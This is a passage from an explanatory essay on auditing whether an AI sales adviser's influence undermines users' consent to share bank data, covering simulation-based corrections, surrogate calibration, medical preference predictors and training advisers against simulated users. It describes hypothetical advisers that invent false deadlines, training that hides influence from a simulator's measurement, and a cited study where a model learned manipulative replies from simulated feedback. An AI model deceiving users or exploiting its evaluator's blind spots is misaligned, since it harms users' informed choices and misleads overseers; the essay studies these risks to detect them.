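An auditor can also estimate how many observations of real people a conventional statistical model would need to predict at least as accurately as the language model. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) call the smallest such number the language model's equivalent sample size.

They tested this on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households. They turned facts about each person, such as age, job, schooling and family, into a short description and asked language models to predict other facts. Then they trained conventional models on larger and larger samples until these predicted as well as the language models. This took data on about 20 people for hourly wages but about 600 for home ownership. The number also depends on the conventional model used, since a better one needs less data to match the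 language models.

An equivalent sample size of 600 measures how accurately a language model predicts individuals, unlike the 417 and 784 above, which measure the precision of a corrected average. It doesn't mean that the model can replace a holdout of 600, because the auditor would still need real answers to find out whether the predictions are too high or too low on average.

The equivalent sample size helps the auditor choose which predictions to use in the correction. If the language model's equivalent sample size for the bank offer is 20, a conventional model trained on the holdout would predict better. The auditor could train it on half the holdout and use it to predict the other half, then swap the halves, so that nobody's own answer contributes to the prediction for them. If the equivalent sample size is 600, the language model's predictions are probably the better choice.

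### Correcting answers to a question nobody has answered

A company may want to know how users would respond to an offer it hasn't yet shown anyone. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects simulated answers using real answers to other questions.

Suppose users have already answered ten offers to share other kinds of data. The auditor simulates their answers to those ten offers and to the bank offer, and uses only the simulated answers to fit a formula that predicts the answer to the bank offer from the other ten. The auditor then puts the real users' ten answers into the formula. If simulated people who refuse to share their location also tend to refuse the bank offer, a real user who refused to share hers gets a lower predicted chance of agreeing to the bank offer, even if her own simulation agreed to everything.

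Fan and colleagues tested ten versions of this idea on film ratings from 500 people. GPT-4.1-mini simulated each person's ratings from their ratings of other films, and the researchers predicted one film at a time as if nobody had rated it. The simulated ratings alone had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ones. Adding the person's real ratings of the remaining films to the prompt raised this to 0.406, but using the same ratings in the best formula raised it to 0.516. In the bank example, going from 0.349 to 0.516 would make a holdout of 400 people as precise as one of about 545, rather than about 455.

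The method also improved predictions from all 13 kinds of simulation that Fan and colleagues tested on the data set of Toubia and colleagues. The biggest improvement was for a fine-tuned model whose uncorrected predictions were nearly useless. Its correlation rose from 0.058 to 0.299, the highest of the 13 after correction. So a simulation can predict individuals poorly and still contain useful information about which answers go together.

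The correction fails if answers to different questions are correlated differently in real people than in the simulations. The simulated Ruth might refuse both location tracking and the bank offer because of her politics, while the real Ruth minds location tracking but trusts her bank. Simulations that make people too similar exaggerate such correlations. Fan and colleagues found that the patterns in simulated and real answers overlapped much more than chance would predict, but no one can check this for a question that no real person has answered.

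The auditor also can't infer from a higher correlation what share of users would agree. To estimate that share, Fan and colleagues have another method, which weights the simulated people so that their combined answers match known human totals on other questions. It also adds artificial respondents who always choose the same option, in case the simulations rarely choose it. On film ratings and opinion polls, the method reduced the gap between simulated and real distributions by 46% to 57%. About half the gap remained, so a holdout is still the better way to measure the adviser's average effect.

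### Why an old correction may fail for a new adviser

After several audits, a company might want to reuse its earlier corrections and skip the next holdout. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when this would work. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of something. The three researchers work at Spotify, which might save time and money by running such tests on simulated users.

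They treat a simulated answer as a surrogate, a term from medicine for a quick measurement that stands in for a slower outcome, as blood pressure does for strokes. From earlier tests, the company learns a calibration function $\mu(x,\hat y)$, the average real answer among people with file $x$ and simulated answer $\hat y$. It then simulates the new test and replaces each simulated answer with the corresponding value of $\mu$. The result is the correct average effect if two assumptions hold:

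- Surrogacy means that once we know a user's file and simulated answer, knowing which condition she was in tells us nothing more about her real answer.
- Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and real answers is the same in the new test as in the earlier ones. The earlier tests must also include people with similar files and simulated answers.

Suppose the company's earlier advisers all relied on facts about the service. When simulated users had a 60% chance of agreeing, 50% of real users agreed, whether they heard from one of those advisers or saw the plain wording. A new adviser tells users that the offer ends tonight. Simulated users still have a 60% chance of agreeing, but 75% of real users now agree. The old correction turns 60% into 50%, so it underestimates agreement by 25 percentage points. Surrogacy has failed because the simulated answers don't capture the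 deadline's effect on real users.

Comparability could fail even if the adviser stayed the same. News of a data breach, for example, might make real users warier without affecting the simulations. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also warns that providers update and replace their models, so a correction fitted today may no longer be valid in six months.

Persson and colleagues tested their method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Readers clicked on the questions less often. GPT-4o-mini predicted the click rate for each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions because random variation in a single prediction tends to make the corrected effect too small.

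| Method | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Uncorrected model | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two rows show machine-learning methods that allow a more complicated relationship between predicted and real click rates. Both estimates are still about a third too small, so Persson and colleagues are generous in concluding that these methods close the gap. With 417 tests, though, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The error is also in the opposite direction from the survey experiments described earlier, where simulated effects were usually too large, so a correction learned from one kind of test could make estimates for another kind worse.

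As Spotify points out, headlines are close to an ideal case. The treatments are short texts that resemble one another, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. A new adviser that holds long conversations would probably be a much harder case.

A company can partly test the assumptions on its old data by fitting the correction on some people and checking on other people whether the corrected answers match the average real answer in each condition. The linear correction failed this test on the Upworthy data. But a correction that passes could still fail for a new adviser. Persson and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the new treatment affected people in a way the simulated answers missed. The corrected effect was 0.12 too high for the old treatment (true effect 0.30) and 0.14 too low for the new one (true effect 0.72).

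They also derive a limit on the error when the old and new data overlap only partly. On the Upworthy data, this limit was 3.30, which is uninformative because an estimated effect on a click rate can't be wrong by more than 2. The actual error in that check was tiny.

Applying a correction to people it wasn't learned from adds another risk. Wang and colleagues learned a correction from the participants in the political study and applied it to simulations of 1,387 other people. When they also estimated the best weight from 115 of the participants, the results for all six models were on average noisier than human data alone. In the bank example, an error of 0.1 in the weight changes the estimate by a tenth of a point, because simulated agreement differs by one point between the holdout and all users. If simulated agreement in the new population differed from the holdout's by 20 points, the same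 error would change the estimate by two points.

Persson and colleagues recommend a small new test on real people when the treatment is unfamiliar or a wrong decision would be expensive. To choose its size $n$, they minimise the expected loss

$$nc+N\ell\,\Pr\big(|\hat\tau_n-\tau|>\kappa\big)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of including one person, $N$ is the number of users the decision affects, and $\ell$ is the cost per user of a wrong decision. The last term is the probability that the estimated effect differs from the true one by more than $\kappa$, the largest error the company can tolerate. Suppose the decision affects 10,000 users, each person in the test costs \$1, a wrong decision costs \$5 per user, and the company can tolerate an error of five points. Without simulations, the expected loss is about \$16,000 with 100 people, \$2,700 with 400, \$1,000 with 900 and \$1,600 with 1,600. So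 a holdout of about 900 people would be a good choice.

### When a holdout is impossible or wrong

If the audit starts after every user has talked to the adviser, the company can still show only the plain page to new users, but they may differ from those who signed up first. A company usually can't assign its customers to a competitor's adviser, though it could pay volunteers to try both. A clinic with 40 patients can't learn much from a holdout of ten, because the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points.

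In other cases a holdout would harm people. If an adviser warns users about fraud or explains the risks of an operation, users in the holdout would decide without information they need. This objection is weaker for the bank adviser, because users can manage without the service and the plain page can state the risks. If the auditor suspects that the adviser manipulates people, the users who get it are at risk, so the company should give it to a small group first and show everyone else the plain page.

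Delaying the adviser is often better than withholding it. Holdout users could decide on the plain page first and get access a week later. The auditor would use only their first decision, so any influence it had on the later one wouldn't affect this estimate. The company should tell all users beforehand that it varies how it presents offers, because telling only the holdout would make the two groups differ in more than access to the adviser.

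If even a delay is unacceptable, the company can use simulations to decide what to examine more closely. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users correctly predicted which of two versions would do better 75% to 80% of the time across 40 A/B tests, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions could help a company drop a consent page that looks likely to mislead people, but the auditor can't use them to work out how many agreements depended on the adviser.

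The auditor could use the errors from earlier audits to report a range for that number. Suppose that in past holdouts on similar offers, simulated agreement with the plain wording was wrong by up to 12 points. If 59% of the simulated users agree to the new offer, the real figure may be anywhere from 47% to 71%. Since 70% agreed with the adviser involved, the share of those agreements that depended on the adviser could be from zero to 76%.

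## Whether a predicted refusal should count against an actual agreement

Suppose simulated Ruth refuses the plain-worded offer, although the real Ruth agreed when the adviser asked. An auditor who takes this as a reason to doubt her agreement is relying on an argument like the following:

1. The simulation predicts that Ruth would have refused in the neutral condition.
2. The prediction is reliable.
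3. So her agreement depended on the adviser.
4. Dependence of this kind undermines consent, so her agreement should count for less.

The medical rule of substituted judgment has the same structure. When a patient can't decide for herself, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to make the choice she would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this rule into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The first three steps of the audit concern facts, and the fourth is the moral claim. An auditor could therefore get all the facts right and still have no good reason to cancel Ruth's agreement.

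The first step requires choosing what counts as refusing. Suppose Ruth would have closed the plain page and come back a month later to agree. If the audit counts only decisions made within a week, her agreement would count as dependent on the adviser. But the adviser only led her to agree sooner, which is a much smaller influence than persuading someone who would never have agreed.

### How often a flag would be right

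Suppose the auditor flags an agreement whenever the simulated user refuses the plain wording. Suppose too that 286 of 1,000 users who agreed with the adviser would have refused the plain wording, which is the figure if the adviser made nobody refuse who would otherwise have agreed. Assume the simulations are right about 73% of the users who would have refused and 73% of those who would have agreed. The 73% is an assumption because nobody has measured this accuracy for a decision like Ruth's.

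The simulations correctly flag 209 (73%) of the 286 users whose agreement depended on the adviser and miss the remaining 77. They also wrongly flag 193 (27%) of the other 714 users, so about 52% of the 402 flags are correct.

An auditor who flagged nobody would be right about 714 of the 1,000 users, almost as many as the simulations get right. The flags are still informative, because a flagged agreement has a 52% chance of being dependent, compared with 28.6% for agreements overall. But a flag on Ruth's agreement would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

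| Accuracy in both directions | Users flagged | Flags that are right | Dependent agreements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 457 | 38% | 114 |
| 73% | 402 | 52% | 77 |
| 80% | 372 | 62% | 57 |
| 96% | 303 | 91% | 11 |

The 60% and 80% rows roughly match the correlations of 0.2 and 0.59 from the studies of individual fidelity. An accuracy of 96% is probably unachievable. People repeated the grocery choices described earlier 85% of the time. If decisions about bank data are no more stable than that, even a model given each person's exact probability of agreeing would be right at most about 92% of the time.

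The true figures could be worse than the table suggests. The 286 users would have refused the plain wording but could be won over by an adviser, so many of them were probably close to agreeing. They will be harder for a simulation to classify than people who would refuse any offer. A holdout can't measure this, because it doesn't show which people who refused the plain page would have given in to the adviser.

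The flags could also be more accurate, because the real data are consistent with up to 714 dependent agreements, and in that case 87% of the flags from the same simulations would be right. The auditor can't say how trustworthy a flag is without assuming some number of dependent agreements.

### Predicting for patients who can't answer

Relatives who choose for a patient are often wrong about what the patient wants. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in various situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better, nor did those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*,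 accuracy in the same review was 79% for questions about the patient's current health and 58% for questions about dementia.

Later research on dementia gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one experiment with only 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who had heard a verbal description did. Understanding the situation may therefore matter as much as knowing the person. In one study of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care nearly doubled the odds of a correct prediction, but in another of 2,750 pairs, no kind of planning reduced the surrogates' errors.

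Like simulations, surrogates can look accurate without identifying the people who would refuse. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. An audit of a popular offer would have the same difficulty, since its purpose is to find the minority who would have said no.

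To improve on relatives' guesses, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and choices in hypothetical medical situations, then use the patterns to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group and ignores her own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaires.

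The closest thing to a test used conventional machine learning instead of a language model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models predicted correctly up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the participants' partners. Starke had earlier criticised the personalised predictor, as Earp and colleagues note.

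Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails regardless of what the patient has written. If she said what she wants in her messages, relatives and doctors should read the messages themselves, because fine-tuning discards the date, the audience and whether she was joking. If she didn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, yet its prediction appears to represent her own view. If the model predicts that she would refuse life support based on the fact that she orders Chinese food and watches horror films, the prediction doesn't rely on her values, even if it is correct.

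Marchegiani's argument is a good one against trusting an unexplained answer, but many useful facts fall between her two cases. Ruth may never have mentioned software that reads bank statements, but she may have told the interviewer that she changed banks because she was defrauded in 2019. That is evidence about Ruth in particular, although someone still has to draw the inference, and Marchegiani could fairly reply that it should be a human reader.

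She also doubts that results from models prompted with an interview apply to models fine-tuned on years of someone's messages. The fine-tuning that worked on the General Social Survey doesn't settle this, because it trained the model on other participants' answers rather than on one person's messages.

An accuracy of about 70% may be useful in medicine because the alternative is a relative who predicts no better, or nobody at all. According to the 2024 proposal, the predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Other bioethicists replied that a predictor used to question surrogates' judgments should clearly outperform them, and Earp and colleagues now concede that the case is strongest if it does. By the same reasoning, a prediction used to question Ruth's own decision should meet a much higher standard, because the auditor can ask her.

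The audit can check its predictions against better evidence than medicine can, because a holdout records what users do with a real offer. Nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants at that moment, so medical researchers compare predictions with answers to hypothetical questions, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains.

### When the adviser is right to change someone's mind

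Even a perfectly reliable prediction that Ruth would have refused wouldn't show that anything was wrong with her consent. Suppose she would have refused the plain wording because she thought the service could move money out of her account, but she agreed after the adviser told her, truthfully, that it could only read the account. Lena would also have refused, but she agreed after the adviser lied to her about the offer ending that night. Both agreements depended on the adviser, but it had corrected Ruth's misunderstanding of the service and pressured Lena with a false deadline.

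In simulation, Ruth and Lena both agree with the adviser and refuse the plain wording. These answers show that the adviser made a difference but not how. If half of the 286 dependent agreements came from true information and half from deception, only 104 of the 402 flags, about one in four, would be for people the adviser had deceived.

Lehner and Yeo's radiology example shows that a count of changed decisions doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. In their invented figures, AI replaces a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 11.5% of cases and a right one with a wrong one in 8%. They can separate the two because they know which patients have cancer, but an auditor has no known correct answer to compare with Ruth's decision.

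A different comparison would help. The auditor could simulate a second adviser that gives the same true information but leaves out the invented deadline.

| | What the real adviser did | Plain wording | Adviser with the same facts and no lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Corrected her mistake | Refuses | Agrees |
| Lena | Invented a deadline | Refuses | Refuses |
| Priya | Invented a deadline | Agrees | Agrees |
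| Joe | Told him nothing that mattered | Agrees | Agrees |

If the simulations are accurate, this comparison flags Lena's case but not Ruth's. To keep the comparison close to what happened, the auditor could take the real transcript up to the lie, replace the lie with a truthful sentence, and simulate only what follows. The result would still depend on whether simulated people react to a deadline as real people do.

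The auditor also has to decide which parts of a conversation count as information. Suppose the adviser tells Omar, truthfully, that fraud on such services is rare, but doesn't mention that the company shares data with lenders. A second adviser limited to the same facts would mislead him in the same way. Adding the missing fact fixes this case, but then the auditor is predicting what Omar would have done if fully informed, and someone has to decide which facts that includes.

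Priya is the reverse case. The adviser lied to her too, but she would have agreed anyway. Her simulation gives the same answers as Joe's in every condition, so neither comparison shows that anything went wrong. Some people would say the lie didn't damage her consent, because she got what she would have chosen without it. Others would say she agreed on a false basis, whatever she would have done otherwise. Either way, the company has a reason to stop the adviser from lying. If an audit counted only dependent agreements, lies would look less serious the more popular the product already was.

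Auditors can find the adviser's lies by checking its claims in the transcripts, without simulating anyone. Simulations might then help estimate how many of the people who heard a lie agreed because of it.

Another difficulty is that what Ruth would have done under the plain wording may not reflect what she cares about. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues, replying to him and other critics, chose her values. In their example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs just because a patient would have refused them out of a morbid fear of needles. Similarly, if Ruth panics at any mention of her bank and later regrets it, an adviser that calms her down may help her make a decision that suits her better.

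This makes sense at a bedside, but it would deprive the audit of its main check, because a holdout shows which users refuse but not whether their refusals fit their values. An auditor who tried to predict which refusals fit Ruth's values could easily end up predicting what the auditor thinks is good for her. It is therefore safer to predict her actual choice, as long as nobody assumes that it shows what she values most.

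### Cancel, ignore or ask again

Cancelling flagged agreements automatically is easiest to defend when nobody can reach the user, waiting is dangerous, and the cancellation is easy to undo. Ruth could reconnect her account in a few minutes but couldn't take back leaked data. The company chose the adviser's wording and profits from the agreements, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the losses from mistakes.

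But cancelling all 402 flagged agreements would undo 193 that didn't depend on the adviser. If half of the rest came from true information, it would undo 297 sound agreements along with 104 that came from deception. That is worthwhile only if leaving a deceptive agreement in place is at least 2.8 times as bad as cancelling a sound one. When transcripts show that the adviser invented a deadline, it is better for the company to ask everyone who heard the lie to decide again, which doesn't require predicting what any of them would have done.

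At the other extreme, one could say that the simulated refusal should not count because only Ruth can speak for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual principle of following the wishes of adults who are able to decide. Consent is something a person gives, and predicting that she would have withheld it is not the same as her withholding it. If a predicted refusal could cancel an agreement, a predicted agreement could presumably override a refusal. The company could then connect the account of someone who had said no, on the grounds that her simulation predicted she would have agreed to a better-worded offer, which hardly anyone would accept.

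Research on AI representatives gives little support for letting a simulation override Ruth's own answer. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning language models to stand in for people in a process for finding consensus, and defines representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the process produces an equivalent outcome. This definition suits a group, which could reach the same conclusion even if a representative expressed Ruth's opinion clumsily. But Ruth is the only participant in her own consent, so nobody else's contribution can make up for a mistake about her. A representative also acts for someone who isn't taking part, whereas Ruth took part and gave her answer.

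These arguments show that a simulation shouldn't decide for Ruth, but not that an auditor must ignore it. An adviser can deceive a capable adult, and even weak evidence that this happened may justify checking with Ruth.

The most defensible response to a flag is therefore to have a person outside the sales team call Ruth, go through the plain text with her, correct anything false the adviser said, and ask whether she wants to keep the connection. Her answer would settle the matter. It would be a new decision based on accurate information, though it wouldn't show what she would have done without the adviser, whose influence may persist.

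At the assumed accuracy of 73%, calling the 402 flagged users would reach 209 of the 286 whose agreement depended on the adviser, compared with about 115 if the company called 402 users at random. At ten minutes each, the flagged calls would take 67 hours, while calling all 1,000 users would take 167. A company with so few users could reasonably call everyone, so the flags matter more for a company with millions of users.

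The calls also have drawbacks. Of the people called, 193 would have agreed anyway, and they learn that somebody doubts their decision. If the simulations stereotype some groups, members of those groups will get more of these calls.

A prediction can also put pressure on the person who hears it. Critics of the medical predictor worry that families will find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist, or feel they must justify disagreeing with it. The 2024 proposal warns that people may give undue weight to a model that sounds confident, and suggests that it report its uncertainty. If the caller told Ruth that a simulation of her had refused, she might withdraw because she assumed the model had noticed something she had missed.

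The company can reduce this pressure by not telling callers whom the simulations flagged. It could mix the flagged users with a random sample of the others and compare how often each group withdraws. If flagged users withdraw no more often than the others, the flags aren't helping to find people who want to reconsider.

Marchegiani proposes an alternative to prediction that would give the caller something more useful to discuss. Her "patient preference retriever" searches a person's writing for relevant statements and presents them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the decision. The caller could tell Ruth that in March she said she would never let an app see her bank statements, and ask if she still feels that way. Ruth might say that she had just read about a data breach at the time, or that she had forgotten and wants to disconnect.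 The caller should also mention statements that favour sharing, because hearing only her most cautious remarks would push her towards refusing.

A company might also use the absence of a flag to defend an agreement, even though the simulations in the example miss 77 dependent ones. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports a similar worry among relatives who have made decisions for patients. Of the 26 interviewed, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but they wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and some feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. If Lena complains that the adviser tricked her, the company shouldn't be able to answer that her simulation would have agreed anyway.

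### Whether people must agree to being simulated

The 2024 proposal would make use of the medical predictor voluntary whenever possible. Patients would decide in advance whether they wanted one, which data it could use, and how much weight it should have compared with their relatives' judgment. For patients who had never been able to make these decisions, the proposal leaves open whether to ask a relative, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or not build the predictor. In their later reply, Earp and colleagues say that hospitals should at first require explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or from someone authorised to decide for her.

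People who would build the predictor without the patient's own consent can argue that she is unable to answer. Ruth can answer, so the auditor should ask her and accept a no. If she refuses, the auditor can still use a holdout group to estimate the adviser's average effect and check the transcripts for lies.

A person can agree to an audit but object to how it is carried out. The philosopher Jakob Mainz has argued that people can have strong preferences about how others work out their wishes. Ruth may be happy for the auditor to use her survey answers but object to a model that uses her messages to her sister. Running the model on the auditor's own computers would keep her file away from outside firms, but it wouldn't remove that objection.

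The auditor should ask for this permission, because if the adviser asked her, her consent to the audit might also depend on the adviser. The auditor should ask on a plain page before she meets the adviser, and say who can question the simulation, what they can ask it, and when it will be deleted. Permission to simulate her answer to a bank offer shouldn't cover questions about her health or her vote.

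Ruth could also decide in advance what should happen when the simulation flags one of her agreements. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive, a document recording her wishes for future treatment, for her to check and correct while she still can. Ruth could likewise review some of her simulation's predictions and then leave an instruction such as "If I agree to share financial data after talking to an AI system, have a person ask me again the next day." The call would then carry out her own wishes, which answers much of the objection that a simulation has no right to question her decision.

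She could leave the same instruction without being simulated. One of the predictor's critics argues that in medicine, it's simpler to help people write advance directives than to predict what they would have written. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write them. An optional setting in a banking app might do no better, but the company could ask every user to choose before the adviser's first message.

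## Advisers trained on simulated people, and errors the two share

A company could also use an audit to change the adviser, either by releasing whichever version has the smallest effect on simulated users or by training the adviser with a penalty for that effect. No real user has talked to the new version before launch, so the auditor has to simulate users' answers both to the adviser and to the plain wording. In an audit after launch, the auditor already knows how real users answered the adviser and has to simulate only their answers to the plain wording.

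### A recommender penalised for changing its users

The closest system that has been developed in detail is for recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a recommender trained to keep people engaged over a long period can do this better by shifting their tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They proposed predicting these shifts before releasing the recommender and training it to avoid them.

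Their user model learns from records of the lists people saw and the items they picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model estimates how likely each set of preferences $u$ is, given the person's history $h$. A fixed rule then turns preferences into a choice $x$ from the next list $s$:

$$P(x\mid s,h)=\sum_u P(x\mid s,u)\,P(u\mid h)$$

Training adjusts the estimated preferences until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To try out a new recommender, the program gives the model that recommender's list, samples a choice from the model's predictions, adds it to the person's history and repeats. This predicts how the person's preferences would develop with a recommender they have never used.

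Ideally, the researchers would have compared these predictions with the preferences a person would develop if she could see all available content and choose freely among it. No such data exist, so they used random recommendations and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. Like an audit's plain wording, a random feed isn't neutral, because it also influences people. And a change it wouldn't have produced may still be good.

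To measure the distance between the two sets of preferences, Carroll and colleagues took the items a person chose with the new recommender and scored them twice:

$$D=\sum_t E\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

The first term is how much she likes each item with her current preferences, and the second is how much she would have liked it after random recommendations. If she now rates angry political videos at 8 but would otherwise have rated them at 3, each one adds 5 to the distance. The penalised recommender's reward gave equal weight to current engagement, to how well items suited the person's original preferences, and to how well they suited her natural ones.

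The test users were simulated because the researchers needed to know their true preferences. These users followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push everyone towards them. The user model learned from 7,500 ten-step histories, without seeing the rules that governed the test users.

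A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove most users' preferences into one narrow region. One that considered only the next choice had the same effect, but weaker. The table gives the sum of the three rewards for the long-term recommenders, and higher sums are better.

| Recommender | True score | Score according to the user model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the test users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
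| Penalised, trained on the test users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Engagement only, trained on the user model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the user model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The user model correctly ranked the penalised recommenders higher, but it gave the engagement-only recommender trained on it more than twice its true score. Most of that error came from predicting that the chosen items would match users' natural preferences (+1.48), when they didn't (−1.83).

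The penalised recommender had the strongest incentive to exploit the user model's errors, because its reward included that model's estimates of these shifts. It didn't do so here, since its true score was slightly higher than the model's estimate. But it could choose among only six kinds of list, whereas an adviser can write almost anything. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, when training used the test users. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but many companies would disagree.

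*Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the idea of a comparison policy further. It proposes limiting how far a system may move people's preferences from where a reference policy would have taken them, both in a single step and in total. When preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people would do in one fixed decision. For the bank adviser, that decision could be whether to accept the plain-worded offer. The limits might allow each conversation to change a user's chance of accepting by up to two percentage points, and all conversations together by up to ten.

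### Why training rewards the simulation's mistakes

Even choosing between finished advisers can produce a false improvement. Suppose a company has 20 versions, each of which raises real agreement by 20 points. The simulation misjudges each version's effect by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the version with the smallest simulated effect will appear to raise agreement by about 11 points. The company will think it has nearly halved the adviser's influence, although the real effect is still 20 points. Running the same simulation again won't reveal the error if it comes from how the model processes that version's messages.

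If the versions' real effects also vary, with the same standard deviation of 5 points, about half of the apparent improvement is real. The chosen version will appear to have an effect of about 7 points, but its real effect will be about 13.

Training can make this worse because it tries far more variations and keeps changing the adviser in whichever direction improves the score. Suppose that over several releases the company rewards the adviser when real users agree and penalises it for its effect on simulated users. Suppose also that the simulation fully captures some of the adviser's influence but only a quarter of the rest.

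| Influence, in percentage points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kind the simulation fully registers | 16 | 4 |
| Kind it registers a quarter of | 4 | 16 |
| Total effect on real users | 20 | 20 |
| Total effect on simulated users | 17 | 8 |

The simulated effect has fallen by more than half, but the adviser influences real people as much as before. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because training keeps whatever scores well. Correcting the simulated effect with a ratio measured before training wouldn't help much. The real effect was then 20/17 times the simulated one, and applying that ratio after training raises the estimate only from 8 points to 9.4.

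*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, describes the same danger. It recommends evaluating simulators as models in their own right, partly because small errors in simulated responses can accumulate and give misleading results about people's long-term welfare.

### What training on simulated users has done so far

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether gains made against a simulated user carry over to real people. They measured helpfulness, not influence. They trained copies of a small language model, changing only the simulated user each copy was trained against. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

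Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The scores in the middle columns of the table, from 0 to 100, come from other language models.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by real people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
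| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but real people liked it no better than the untrained assistant, though the margin of error for that comparison allows for a small improvement or decline. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a real gain. Using a larger model for the role-playing user didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using one for the fine-tuned user did.

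Simulated users may be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers cooperated too readily, gave all their information at the start, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

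Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't guarantee a better simulator, however. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which was trained on the same collection of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used, and it scored only 62.0. Customer service conversations are very different from those in that collection, so the training data probably need to resemble the situation under test. For the bank adviser, that would mean real conversations about sharing financial data.

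In *DiPS* (2026), an experiment on persuading people to evacuate, simulated and human participants agreed to leave at similar overall rates, but different persuasion methods worked best on each group. The researchers' own method did poorly in simulation but worked well on the human participants, who were role-playing residents rather than facing a real emergency. A company using simulation to choose between methods could therefore check that overall agreement rates match and still pick the wrong adviser.

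Researchers often test on other simulators instead, which is cheaper. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a purpose-trained user simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role, when tested on each of nine simulated users they had not met in training. This is evidence against overfitting to one simulator's quirks, but the agents could still be exploiting errors that all nine share.

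Training on simulated users can also teach a model to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model, to get positive feedback from simulated users in conversations about therapy, bookings, personal decisions and politics. When the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to produce such replies within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

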